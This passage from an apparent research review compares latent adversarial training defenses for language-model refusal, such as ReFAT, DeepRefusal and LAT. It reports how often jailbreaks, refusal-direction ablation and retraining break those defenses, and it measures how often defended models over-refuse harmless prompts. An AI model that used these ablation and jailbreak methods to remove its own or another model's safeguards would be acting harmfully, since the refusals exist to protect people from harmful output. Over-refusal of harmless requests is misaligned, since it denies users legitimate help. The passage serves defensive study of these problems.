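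| Gemma 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

On Llama 3, most of LATPC's resistance to this attack came from the correction, even if the attack's true success rate with the correction is closer to the 30.8% that the paper reports elsewhere. This is puzzling because the correction moves activations toward the harmless region, which should make refusals rarer. On Mistral, it did make them rarer. The uncorrected Mistral model resisted the attack well, but it also refused 83% of harmless prompts, so the attack's low success rate is weak evidence that the training worked.

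### How often to remove the direction

DeepRefusal's two random switches are each on with probability $p$, so in a 32-layer model, training removes the refusal direction from each token's residual stream an average of $32p^2$ times. Xie and colleagues varied $p$ and kept the harmful openings throughout. They attacked each model in two ways, by removing the original chat model's refusal direction and by removing one recomputed from the trained model.

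| $p$ | Average removals per token | GCG, ASR | Original direction removed, ASR | Recomputed direction removed, ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 34% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 22% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 15.7 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 32.0 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

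Almost all the gain in robustness comes by $p=0.5$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers GCG's success by only 2 points but makes the model refuse 42 more of the 200 harmless prompts.

The $p=0.3$ model mostly withstood the removal of its original refusal direction, but removing the recomputed one still broke its refusals on 73.5% of requests. It had apparently moved its refusal signal to a new direction that was just as easy to remove, which is the failure that Coalson and Hong suspected in ablation training generally. At $p=0.5$, removing the recomputed direction no longer worked either. With eight removals per token instead of three, a single replacement signal may survive too rarely to be useful, so the model has to learn something more redundant.

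In other methods, too, strengthening the perturbation stops helping beyond some point. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of their target-free perturbations on Qwen 2.5 7B from 5 to 15, the trained model became much more robust. Beyond 15, it became slightly less robust and refused more harmless requests. Yi and colleagues report that LATPC improved as they included more coordinates of the mean difference, up to about 80%, and then got worse, though their main experiments use only 30%. The result of comparing two methods at one setting each can therefore depend heavily on the settings chosen.

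### Fixed, refreshed and per-layer directions

On Llama 3 8B, Xie and colleagues also tried replacing DeepRefusal's single fixed direction with either a separate direction for each layer or a direction recomputed during training, as in ReFAT.

| | One fixed direction | One direction per layer | Refreshed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, ASR | 2.0% | 68.0% | 14.0% |
| CodeAttack, ASR | 0.2% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
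| Prefilling, ASR | 0.4% | 0.4% | 76.2% |
| Original direction removed, ASR | 0.4% | 74.5% | 69.3% |
| Recomputed direction removed, ASR | 0.2% | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 5.94 | 6.07 | 5.09 |

Both alternatives still protected well against CodeAttack, which succeeds 46.7% of the time when the model trains on openings without ablation. They gave almost no protection against direction removal. Resistance to CodeAttack evidently doesn't require the carefully selected direction.

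ReFAT uses directions that are both refreshed and specific to each layer, yet it greatly reduced the success of direction removal in Yu and colleagues' tests. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because the attack in those tests was weaker. The results against GCG are similar. The refreshed version of DeepRefusal reduced GCG's success rate from 24.0% to 14.0%, and ReFAT reduced it from 27.1% to 13.3%, though the studies used different requests and judges.

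If there is a real conflict, the choice of layers could explain it. ReFAT doesn't intervene in the first quarter of the layers, while DeepRefusal can intervene at any layer. Yi and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts are largely mixed together in the early layers of Llama 3. A mean difference computed there may mostly capture topic or wording, so removing it would disturb the model without imitating a jailbreak. Using a single direction that tests have shown to control refusal avoids this problem.

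Xie and colleagues blame instability, since the refreshed direction often failed such a test. But ReFAT doesn't test its directions, so instability can't be the whole explanation unless something else in ReFAT makes a poor direction less harmful. Subtraction might do this, if ReFAT uses it. When the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts are close, subtracting their difference changes little, whereas projection removes the activation's whole component along the direction, even if that direction is uninformative.

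The prefilling result for the refreshed direction may come from a difference in the training data. With training on harmful openings and no ablation, prefilling attacks succeeded only 3.0% of the time. The refreshed version supposedly trained on the same openings, yet the attacks succeeded 76.2% of the time, close to the 83.7% for the version trained without openings. If the researchers left the openings out of this run, it should be compared with that version, and refreshing the direction would have *reduced* GCG's success rate from 50% to 14%. Alternatively, the unstable direction may have disrupted what the model learned from the openings, which would fit the model's low MT-Bench score. Xie and colleagues don't explain the 76.2% or specify how often they refreshed the direction or how many prompts they computed it from.

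Two retraining runs would narrow this down. One would restrict the refreshed version to layers 8 to 32, and the other would replace projection with subtraction. Until someone does these runs, the test supports using a fixed direction within DeepRefusal but is poor evidence that refreshing is a mistake in general.

### Does the search need a target?

In LAT, the corresponding choice is the search objective. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted with untargeted LAT in an appendix and found the untargeted version about as good against some attacks and much worse against others. Yi and colleagues' baselines show a similar split on Llama 3 8B. PAIR succeeded on 39.0% of HarmBench requests with untargeted LAT and 11.3% with targeted LAT, but GPTFuzzer succeeded on 0.4% with untargeted LAT and 6.3% with targeted LAT. The comparison from Yi and colleagues may not isolate the effect of targeting,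 because the two models may also differ in their training data and in whether their loss penalizes harmful answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether targeted perturbations add anything to ordinary fine-tuning, though on backdoors instead of jailbreaks. They took five models that behaved harmfully when a prompt contained a secret trigger and fine-tuned each to prefer harmless answers, once with perturbations and once without, using the same data both times. When the training prompts included approximate reconstructions of the triggers, a reward model's average safety scores on triggered prompts ranged from −12.7 to 0.6 without perturbations and from 0.7 to 3.8 with them. Fine-tuning with perturbations also did well when the training prompts contained no reconstructed triggers.

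By contrast, in the untargeted experiments of Casper and colleagues, LAT sometimes strengthened a backdoor. In the targeted experiments, the researchers knew roughly what the bad behavior looked like and could search for activations that produced it. But the two studies used different backdoors and models, so targeting is only one possible reason for the different outcomes.

### One direction or many

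Chen and colleagues dispensed with the target and asked whether it helps to train against many directions at once. On Qwen 2.5 7B they compared four versions that, by their account, were otherwise identical:

- fine-tuning with no perturbation;
- one direction optimized toward a fixed harmful answer;
- the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions found by their target-free search;
- all 512 directions.

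The two measures were the harmfulness of each model's answers and how unlikely the model was to refuse while the 512 directions perturbed it. The version trained without perturbations learned the refusals fastest but was the most vulnerable on both measures. Training with one targeted direction reduced this vulnerability somewhat. Training with the 64 dissimilar directions reduced it much more, and using all 512 brought no further improvement.

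The test doesn't establish that the variety of the perturbations matters rather than their number, though the researchers call it causal evidence for this. Going from one direction to 64 also replaces a targeted search with a target-free one. The match between 64 and 512 shows that 64 directions are enough, but 64 similar or randomly chosen directions from the same set might have done equally well. Training against those would have been the natural control.

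Their other measurements suggest that variety is useful only among directions that already break refusal. One way to measure variety is the effective rank of the shifts that the directions cause at layer 20,

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of average shifts. It equals 1 if all the shifts lie along one line and 64 if 64 shifts are perpendicular and equally long. Random starting directions had an effective rank of 55 but seldom broke refusal. After two search steps the effective rank was lower, at 40, but most of the answers were harmful.

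A separate test kept the target-free search and varied only the number of directions. Increasing the number from 16 to 64 made the trained model considerably more robust, while increasing it to 512 added little robustness and slightly increased over-refusal. This is the better evidence that a model benefits from training against more than a few shared directions. The single direction in the four-way test is also a much weaker attack than full targeted LAT, which optimizes a separate vector for every token at several layers. Since the test of different numbers of directions didn't include ReFAT, it can't show whether 64 optimized directions beat one refusal direction computed from averages.

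### Which layers to perturb

The depth of a perturbation matters because only later layers can detect and repair its effects. A perturbation at layer 4 of 32 leaves 28 layers to do this, while one at layer 30 leaves two. But an early layer may not yet represent harm clearly enough for a perturbation there to affect refusal specifically. The methods handle this tradeoff very differently.

| Method | Layers perturbed | Basis for the choice |
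|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, Llama 3 8B | 8 to 32 | Four ranges tried, scored on 40 prompts |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 3 8B | Any of the 32, at random | No comparison of layers reported |
| LATPC, Llama 3 8B | 8, 16, 24, 30 | Taken from targeted LAT |
| Targeted LAT against jailbreaks | Embeddings and 8, 16, 24, 30 | Rule of thumb after trials |
| Targeted LAT against backdoors | 4, 12, 20, 28 | The same rule of thumb |
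| Untargeted LAT, Llama 2 7B | 4 | Search over layers |
| Target-free method | 10 | No comparison of layers reported |

Researchers who searched for the best single layer for LAT usually chose an early one. Casper et al. chose layer 4 of Llama 2 7B. He et al., who tuned LAT for classifying film reviews, got their best results from layer 4 in Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 1.4B, and from layer 8 in Qwen 2.5 3B. But Yu et al. chose roughly the last three-quarters of the layers for ReFAT. Each choice may suit its method, because a gradient search can find a damaging perturbation even in layers that represent harm poorly, while a difference between averages is informative only in layers where harmful and harmless prompts have separated. The evidence for ReFAT's range is thin, since with 40 prompts, one successful attack changes the score by 2.5 points.

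The best layer also depends on the task. In their lower-compute version of LAT, He and colleagues attacked layer 4 of Pythia for classifying film reviews, layer 12 for detecting spam and layer 18 for checking passwords. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed evenly spaced layers to defend against jailbreaks. But when they added LAT to a method that makes a model forget dangerous knowledge by scrambling its activations at one layer, perturbing the activations just before that layer worked best.

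He and colleagues also warn against very late layers, but for the repair rather than the attack. They froze the Pythia film-review classifier and trained a small correction at a single layer. GCG succeeded much more often when this correction was late in the network than when it was early or in the middle. They suggest that by the last layers the disturbance has spread too far for a small correction to remove. The result doesn't carry over directly to methods that train weights throughout the model, because earlier layers can adapt too. It is more relevant to LATPC, which trains weights only at its four selected layers, so few of the trained weights come after the later perturbations.

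Yi and colleagues removed refusal features at four positions within a layer and measured how often a model then answered HarmBench requests harmfully. They did not retrain the model for each position, so the figures measure the strength of the attack, not the robustness a model would gain from training against it.

| Where the features are removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 34.1% |
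| Output of the attention component | 6.8% |
| Output of the MLP | 8.0% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | 38.6% |

The researchers conclude that the end of a layer is the best place to intervene. However, the residual stream leaving one layer is the same vector that enters the next, so the top and bottom rows describe nearly the same intervention one layer apart. The low figure for the MLP is harder to interpret. In Llama-style models the layer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, so subtracting a vector $v$ from that output gives

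$$\tilde x+\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde x)-v\big)=\big(\tilde x+\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde x)\big)-v,$$

which is the same as subtracting $v$ from the residual stream leaving the layer. If the vector were the same, the two rates would have to be equal. The researchers presumably computed a new mean difference at each point, and the one from the MLP was probably smaller or pointed elsewhere. The gap between 8.0% and 38.6% would then come from the choice of vector, not from the place of the intervention.

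### The missing comparison at the same layer

None of these tests directly compares a refusal direction with a learned attack. That would require training one model with each while keeping the layer, data and perturbation size the same. No such experiment seems to have been published.

The closest experiment to a direct comparison is Casper and colleagues' control with random perturbations. Optimized perturbations outperformed random ones throughout in image classification, but in text classification they did so mainly where normal accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced. So optimizing a perturbation can work better than adding noise, but the control did not use a refusal direction, and the researchers did not test their models against jailbreaks.

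A suitable experiment could add a vector of fixed length to the activations of harmful prompts at one layer where removing the refusal direction reliably switches refusal off:

$$h_t'=h_t+\epsilon\,u_t,\qquad \lVert u_t\rVert=1.$$

If $\epsilon$ is the length of the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts, setting $u_t=-\hat r$ subtracts that difference, as in one reading of ReFAT. Each version of the training would then set $u_t$ differently.

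| Choice of $u_t$ | What the step from the previous row tests |
|---|---|
| Random, the same for all prompts | – |
| Reversed refusal direction, fixed before training | Whether the refusal direction beats noise |
| Reversed refusal direction, refreshed | Whether the direction should follow the model |
| Optimized, shared by the batch | Whether gradient descent finds a better shared direction |
| Optimized for each prompt | Whether prompts need different directions |
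| Optimized for each prompt and token | Whether tokens need different directions |

All versions would need the same requests, trained weights and losses, including any term against harmful answers. Another useful version would restrict the search to vectors perpendicular to $\hat r$. If that training still protected the model against real jailbreaks, there would have to be useful perturbations that ablation can't imitate.

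However, an optimized vector does more damage than the refusal direction at the same length, and the tests of $p$ show how much robustness and over-refusal can change with attack strength. The experiment should therefore include a second set of runs in which each version's $\epsilon$ produces the same initial drop in the probability of refusal. It should also cover several strengths, so that the methods can be compared at equal over-refusal, and at least one earlier and one later layer, since the best depth may differ between methods.

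Most of the compute would again go to testing. Reliably distinguishing a 10% success rate from 14% takes about 1,000 requests per model if each model gets its own sample. At 20 minutes per request, GCG alone would need over 300 GPU-hours per model. Giving every model the same requests would reduce the number of requests needed, because the researchers could compare the models' answers to each request.

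If the refreshed refusal direction did as well as a separate search for each prompt, a developer could skip the search. If the optimized shared direction matched the separate search and beat the refusal direction, gradient descent would be worth using, but one search per batch could be enough. The full LAT procedure would be justified only if perturbations optimized separately for each prompt did clearly better than both.

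## White-box tests on the activations of trained models

An evaluator who has a trained model's weights can compute a new refusal direction from its activations, remove it and count how often the model still refuses. Unlike a jailbreak prompt, this test can show whether training gave the model several ways to refuse or only moved refusal to a new direction. In the few such tests so far, untargeted LAT left refusal easy to remove. ReFAT made a small Llama model keep refusing after more directions were removed, but also made it refuse many more harmless requests.

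### Refusal after untargeted LAT

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, even though it perturbs a model in many. Using the code from Casper and colleagues, they trained one version of Llama 2 7B Chat with embedding attacks and another with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They then measured the differences in activation between paired harmful and harmless instructions. Two components explained about 74% of the variation in these differences in the LAT model (54% and 20%), compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the embedding-trained one.

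This doesn't show that the LAT model uses two directions to refuse. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the differences also reflect topic and wording. The researchers removed only one direction at a time, so the role of the second component is unknown.

One test computed a refusal direction for each model at layer 14 and removed it while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. Another test used directions from other models.

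| Source of the direction | Original refuses | Embedding-trained refuses | LAT refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| The LAT model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

With each model's own direction, LAT appears slightly weaker than the original, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9% to 23.9% for the original).

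The embedding-trained model's 38.1% refusal rate overstates its resistance, because removing its own refusal direction was a poor attack. When the LAT model's direction was removed instead, it refused only 13.7% of the requests. An attacker can use whichever direction works best, so the lowest figure in each column is the fairest measure. By that measure, the LAT model is the most resistant of the three, refusing 16.9% of the harmful requests compared with 10.8% for the original model, though it still answers most of them.

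These results apply to untargeted LAT on one older model, and Abbas and colleagues did not test targeted LAT. ReFAT and DeepRefusal both report benchmark tests in which removing the refusal direction also jailbroke targeted LAT models, but neither paper examines how LAT had changed the activations.

### Removing one direction after another

A model that still refuses harmful requests after one direction is removed may stop refusing after a second is removed. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, tested this on Llama 3.2 1B. They removed up to 20 directions one at a time, computing each new direction from the altered model. After each removal, they tested the model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. They recorded when the whole 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate on harmful requests first fell below 30%.

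The original model reached this point after 4 directions. The ReFAT model reached it after 9 directions when trained for one pass over the data, and after 12 when trained for three. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers for three passes reached it after 5, so most of the gain seems to come from ablation during training.

However, ReFAT also refused 23.8% of harmless requests after one pass and 21.2% after three, compared with 7.8% for the original model. Some of the refusals that remain after an attack may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse rather than a second way of recognizing harm.

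Over-refusal can't explain most of ReFAT's advantage against repeated ablation. Averaged over the attack, from 0 to 20 ablated directions, the refusal rate on harmful requests exceeded the rate on harmless ones by 16 percentage points for the original model, 31 for ReFAT with one pass and 44 for ReFAT with three. With nine directions ablated, the one-pass model refused only 0.8% of harmless requests.

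The researchers also used gradient descent to search for a set of directions to remove all at once. They optimized the set to make refusals of harmful requests unlikely while changing responses to harmless ones as little as possible. They ran this search on the original model and the one-pass ReFAT model.

| Directions removed | Original, harmful refused | Original, harmless refused | Original, gap | ReFAT, harmful refused | ReFAT, harmless refused | ReFAT, gap |
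|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 5.4% | 47.6 | 60.0% | 18.2% | 41.8 |
| 4 | 31.2% | 4.6% | 26.6 | 53.0% | 21.8% | 31.2 |
| 8 | 16.0% | 3.0% | 13.0 | 40.8% | 20.6% | 20.2 |
| 16 | 26.8% | 3.2% | 23.6 | 75.8% | 26.4% | 49.4 |

ReFAT's large lead in the last row probably reflects a failure to find the strongest attack. Both models refused more often with 16 directions removed than with eight. The best attack with 16 should be at least about as strong as the best with eight, because an attacker could keep the best eight directions and add eight that hardly matter.

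The search's objective may explain the failure. It measured refusal by the probability of a single opening token, apparently "I", which usually begins Llama's refusals. Of the four attacks on ReFAT, the one with 16 directions lowered this probability the most but left the most refusals, presumably because the model began its refusals with different words.

With eight directions removed, ReFAT's refusal rate on harmful requests was 25 points higher than the original model's, but the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests was only 7 points wider. With one direction removed, its gap was narrower than the original's. Repeated ablation was also the stronger attack on ReFAT. It brought refusal below 30% after nine directions, and the optimized search never brought it that low. The 75.8% figure is therefore not an estimate of ReFAT's robustness to a determined attacker.

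### Adding distillation to ReFAT

Merchan and colleagues then tried to reduce ReFAT's over-refusal with distillation, training the model to imitate its original version's output probabilities at the end of each prompt. LAT's KL penalty similarly keeps a model close to its original answers on harmless data. To separate the effects of ablation and distillation, they trained four new models on the same examples for the same number of updates, one with ablation, one with distillation, one with both and one with neither. The "after ablation" columns show refusal after the evaluator removes one direction, which is computed separately for each model.

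| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harmful refused after ablation | Harmless refused after ablation | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100.0% | 15.6% | 98.0% | 20.2% | 45.9% |
| Distillation | 98.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 7.6% | 46.3% |
| Ablation | 100.0% | 27.2% | 87.8% | 20.4% | 45.4% |
| Both | 97.0% | 1.6% | 77.6% | 0.6% | 42.2% |

Distillation reduced the ablation-trained model's refusals of harmless requests from 27.2% to 1.6%. Without ablation, it slightly increased them. The interaction between the two ingredients is the difference between these effects:

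$$(1.6-27.2)-(18.2-15.6)=-28.2\ \text{points}.$$

The combined model still refused 77.6% of harmful requests after the ablation and almost no harmless ones, so over-refusal can't account for its resistance.

Combining the two ingredients reduced general ability. MMLU accuracy fell by 3.7 points from the original model's 45.9%, although neither ingredient alone lowered it by more than about half a point. On the math problems in GSM8K, the size of the loss depends on the scoring. Accuracy fell from 32.6% to 16.2% when an answer counted only if it followed the required marker, but from 43.8% to 41.2% when the last number in the response counted. The model had mostly stopped formatting its answers as asked, while its arithmetic declined much less.

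The table also shows that testing with a single direction can be misleading. The model trained with neither ingredient still refused 98.0% of harmful requests after the ablation, more than the ablation-trained model did. It also refused more harmless requests than before, which suggests that the removed direction didn't control refusal at all. The evaluator probably failed to find the right one. In the longer test, where ordinary fine-tuning was followed by repeated ablation, five directions were enough.

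Each of the four models comes from one training run with a single random seed, so the confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The runs were also very short, with 512 examples and eight weight updates, and ReFAT recomputes its refusal direction every four updates. Yu and colleagues' original recipe makes about 317 updates on Llama 3 8B. The 28-point interaction is too large to come from the choice of prompts, but another seed or a longer run could change it considerably.

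### Where the evaluator looks

The number of directions needed also depends on which layers the evaluator searches. Merchan and colleagues normally left out the last fifth of the layers, as Arditi and colleagues' published code does. Their own training method pulls the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts together and also uses distillation. A model trained this way withstood repeated ablation under the usual search until it had lost 11 directions.

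When the search covered every layer, breaking the newly trained model took only three directions, two of them from layers previously left out. The original model became harder to break by the same measure. Its refusal rate first dipped below 30% after two directions, but the confidence interval never fell entirely below that threshold, even after 20. The new training had apparently moved much of the refusal signal into layers that the usual search excluded.

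The researchers did not repeat the full search on ReFAT, so its counts of 9 and 12 directions might also shrink. ReFAT removes the refusal direction in the last layers during training, so the signal is less likely to have moved there, but only a test could rule this out.

Token position can matter in the same way. Brugere and colleagues trained their defense, INSEP, to resist directions computed at the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing such a direction gave an average harm score of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Computing the direction one token earlier raised this to 0.128, though the undefended model scored 0.763 under the same attack.

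ReFAT's advantage was smaller on the other model that Merchan and colleagues tried. The original Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell below the 30% mark after two directions were ablated, and the ReFAT version did so after four. ReFAT also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 3.2% to 38.2%. Merchan and colleagues then tested the Llama models on prompts from HarmBench, XSTest and OR-Bench, using the directions they had already found. After four directions were ablated, the ReFAT model refused 27.4% of the harmful requests and the original refused 5.2%. Before any ablation, however, the ReFAT model refused 54.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 35.0% for the original.

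None of this training hid the difference between harmful and harmless requests: a simple linear classifier could tell them apart from the activations with about 99% accuracy in every Llama version tested. Such a classifier doesn't necessarily find the direction that controls refusal. In INSEP's version of Llama 3.2 1B, one direction still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but removing it produced a harm score of only 0.036. A model can therefore keep the information it needs to refuse even when the evaluator's usual way of computing a refusal direction no longer works.

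### ReFAT and LAT under the same attacks

Only Brugere and colleagues have compared ReFAT and targeted LAT under several attacks that compute new directions from each trained model. The harm scores below are for the four attacks that edit the weights, averaged over eight models.

| Attack | Original | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 0.455 | 0.436 | 0.643 |
| Ablation with an offset | 0.462 | 0.043 | 0.563 |
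| Several local directions removed | 0.418 | 0.139 | 0.518 |
| Automated search over attack settings | 0.820 | 0.506 | 0.704 |

ReFAT did worse than no defense under three of the four attacks, including plain ablation, the kind of attack it trains on. This conflicts with the results from Yu and colleagues and from Merchan and colleagues. One reason is that plain ablation was a weak attack on some of the original models. On Llama 3.2 1B, plain ablation scored 0.452 against the original and 0.637 against ReFAT, while the automated search scored 0.832 against the original and 0.636 against ReFAT. An attacker who could choose the best attack would have done somewhat worse against ReFAT than against the original.

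The two groups' ReFAT models also differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. On this same Llama, Brugere and colleagues' version refused 7% of them, while Merchan and colleagues' one-pass version refused 24%. The test prompts differ, but the training in the benchmark study may also have changed the model less. Tuning helped only a little. Under plain ablation, the top-ranked ReFAT version of Qwen 2.5 7B had a harm score of 0.666, compared with 0.734 at the default settings.

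The Llama 3.2 1B model improves LAT's average under plain ablation because it refused most of the harmless requests too. On the other seven models, LAT averages about 0.50 and the originals average about 0.46. LAT therefore offered no general protection against plain ablation.

Its low score under ablation with an offset is harder to interpret because, as Brugere and colleagues warn, an attack that reduces a model to nonsense also gets a low harm score. The automated search was the strongest attack on average. LAT did better against it than ReFAT, but harmful answers were still common.

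### Refusals that begin in different ways

Labunets tested directly whether varied refusal openings make a model harder to ablate. He fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 chemistry questions. The questions stayed the same, but the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. He measured how varied the openings were with the stable rank, which for the opening tokens is

$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

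where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If every refusal begins with "I", the stable rank is 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4.

For activations, the stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 when the differences between harmful and harmless prompts all lie along one line. Training on more varied openings raised the stable rank in the middle and later layers. Labunets compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions, and found that removing one direction lowered refusal less in the models trained on more varied openings. At other stages of training, the largest drop in refusal was 55 points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16.

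The questions were harmless, so the model learned to avoid a topic rather than to recognize harm. Labunets also computed each direction from the same prompts he tested it on, which favors the attacker. But he never removed more than one direction, so varied openings could make a single ablation less effective while leaving repeated ablation nearly as effective as before.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) also changes only the refusals, spreading each one over more of the answer. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in the original models, but the models trained on extended refusals still refused more than 90% of the time. Before ablation, their MMLU scores fell by only 0.5% to 1.3%. Ablation then reduced their general ability more than it did the original models', and none remained fully coherent. The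 high refusal rate is an obstacle for an attacker, but some of it comes with damage to the model.

Coalson and Hong report that refusals written by another model often differ in tone or structure from the target model's own, which made it harder for their ablation training to build new refusal mechanisms. They therefore trained each model on its own refusals. A comparison between ablation and LAT would need to use the same refusals for both, since the wording alone can affect how well refusal survives.

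### Why this doesn't protect open weights

People who use a model through a company's servers can't change its activations or weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can change both. Removing even 20 directions takes little computation, as Merchan and colleagues point out. An attacker can also retrain the model on harmful answers, which changes the weights that produce refusals, however many directions those refusals depend on.

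Brugere and colleagues tried such retraining on Llama 3.2 1B. After 100 training steps, the average harm score was 0.727 for the original model, 0.769 for ReFAT and 0.790 for LAT. The other five defenses, including their own, scored between 0.705 and 0.762.
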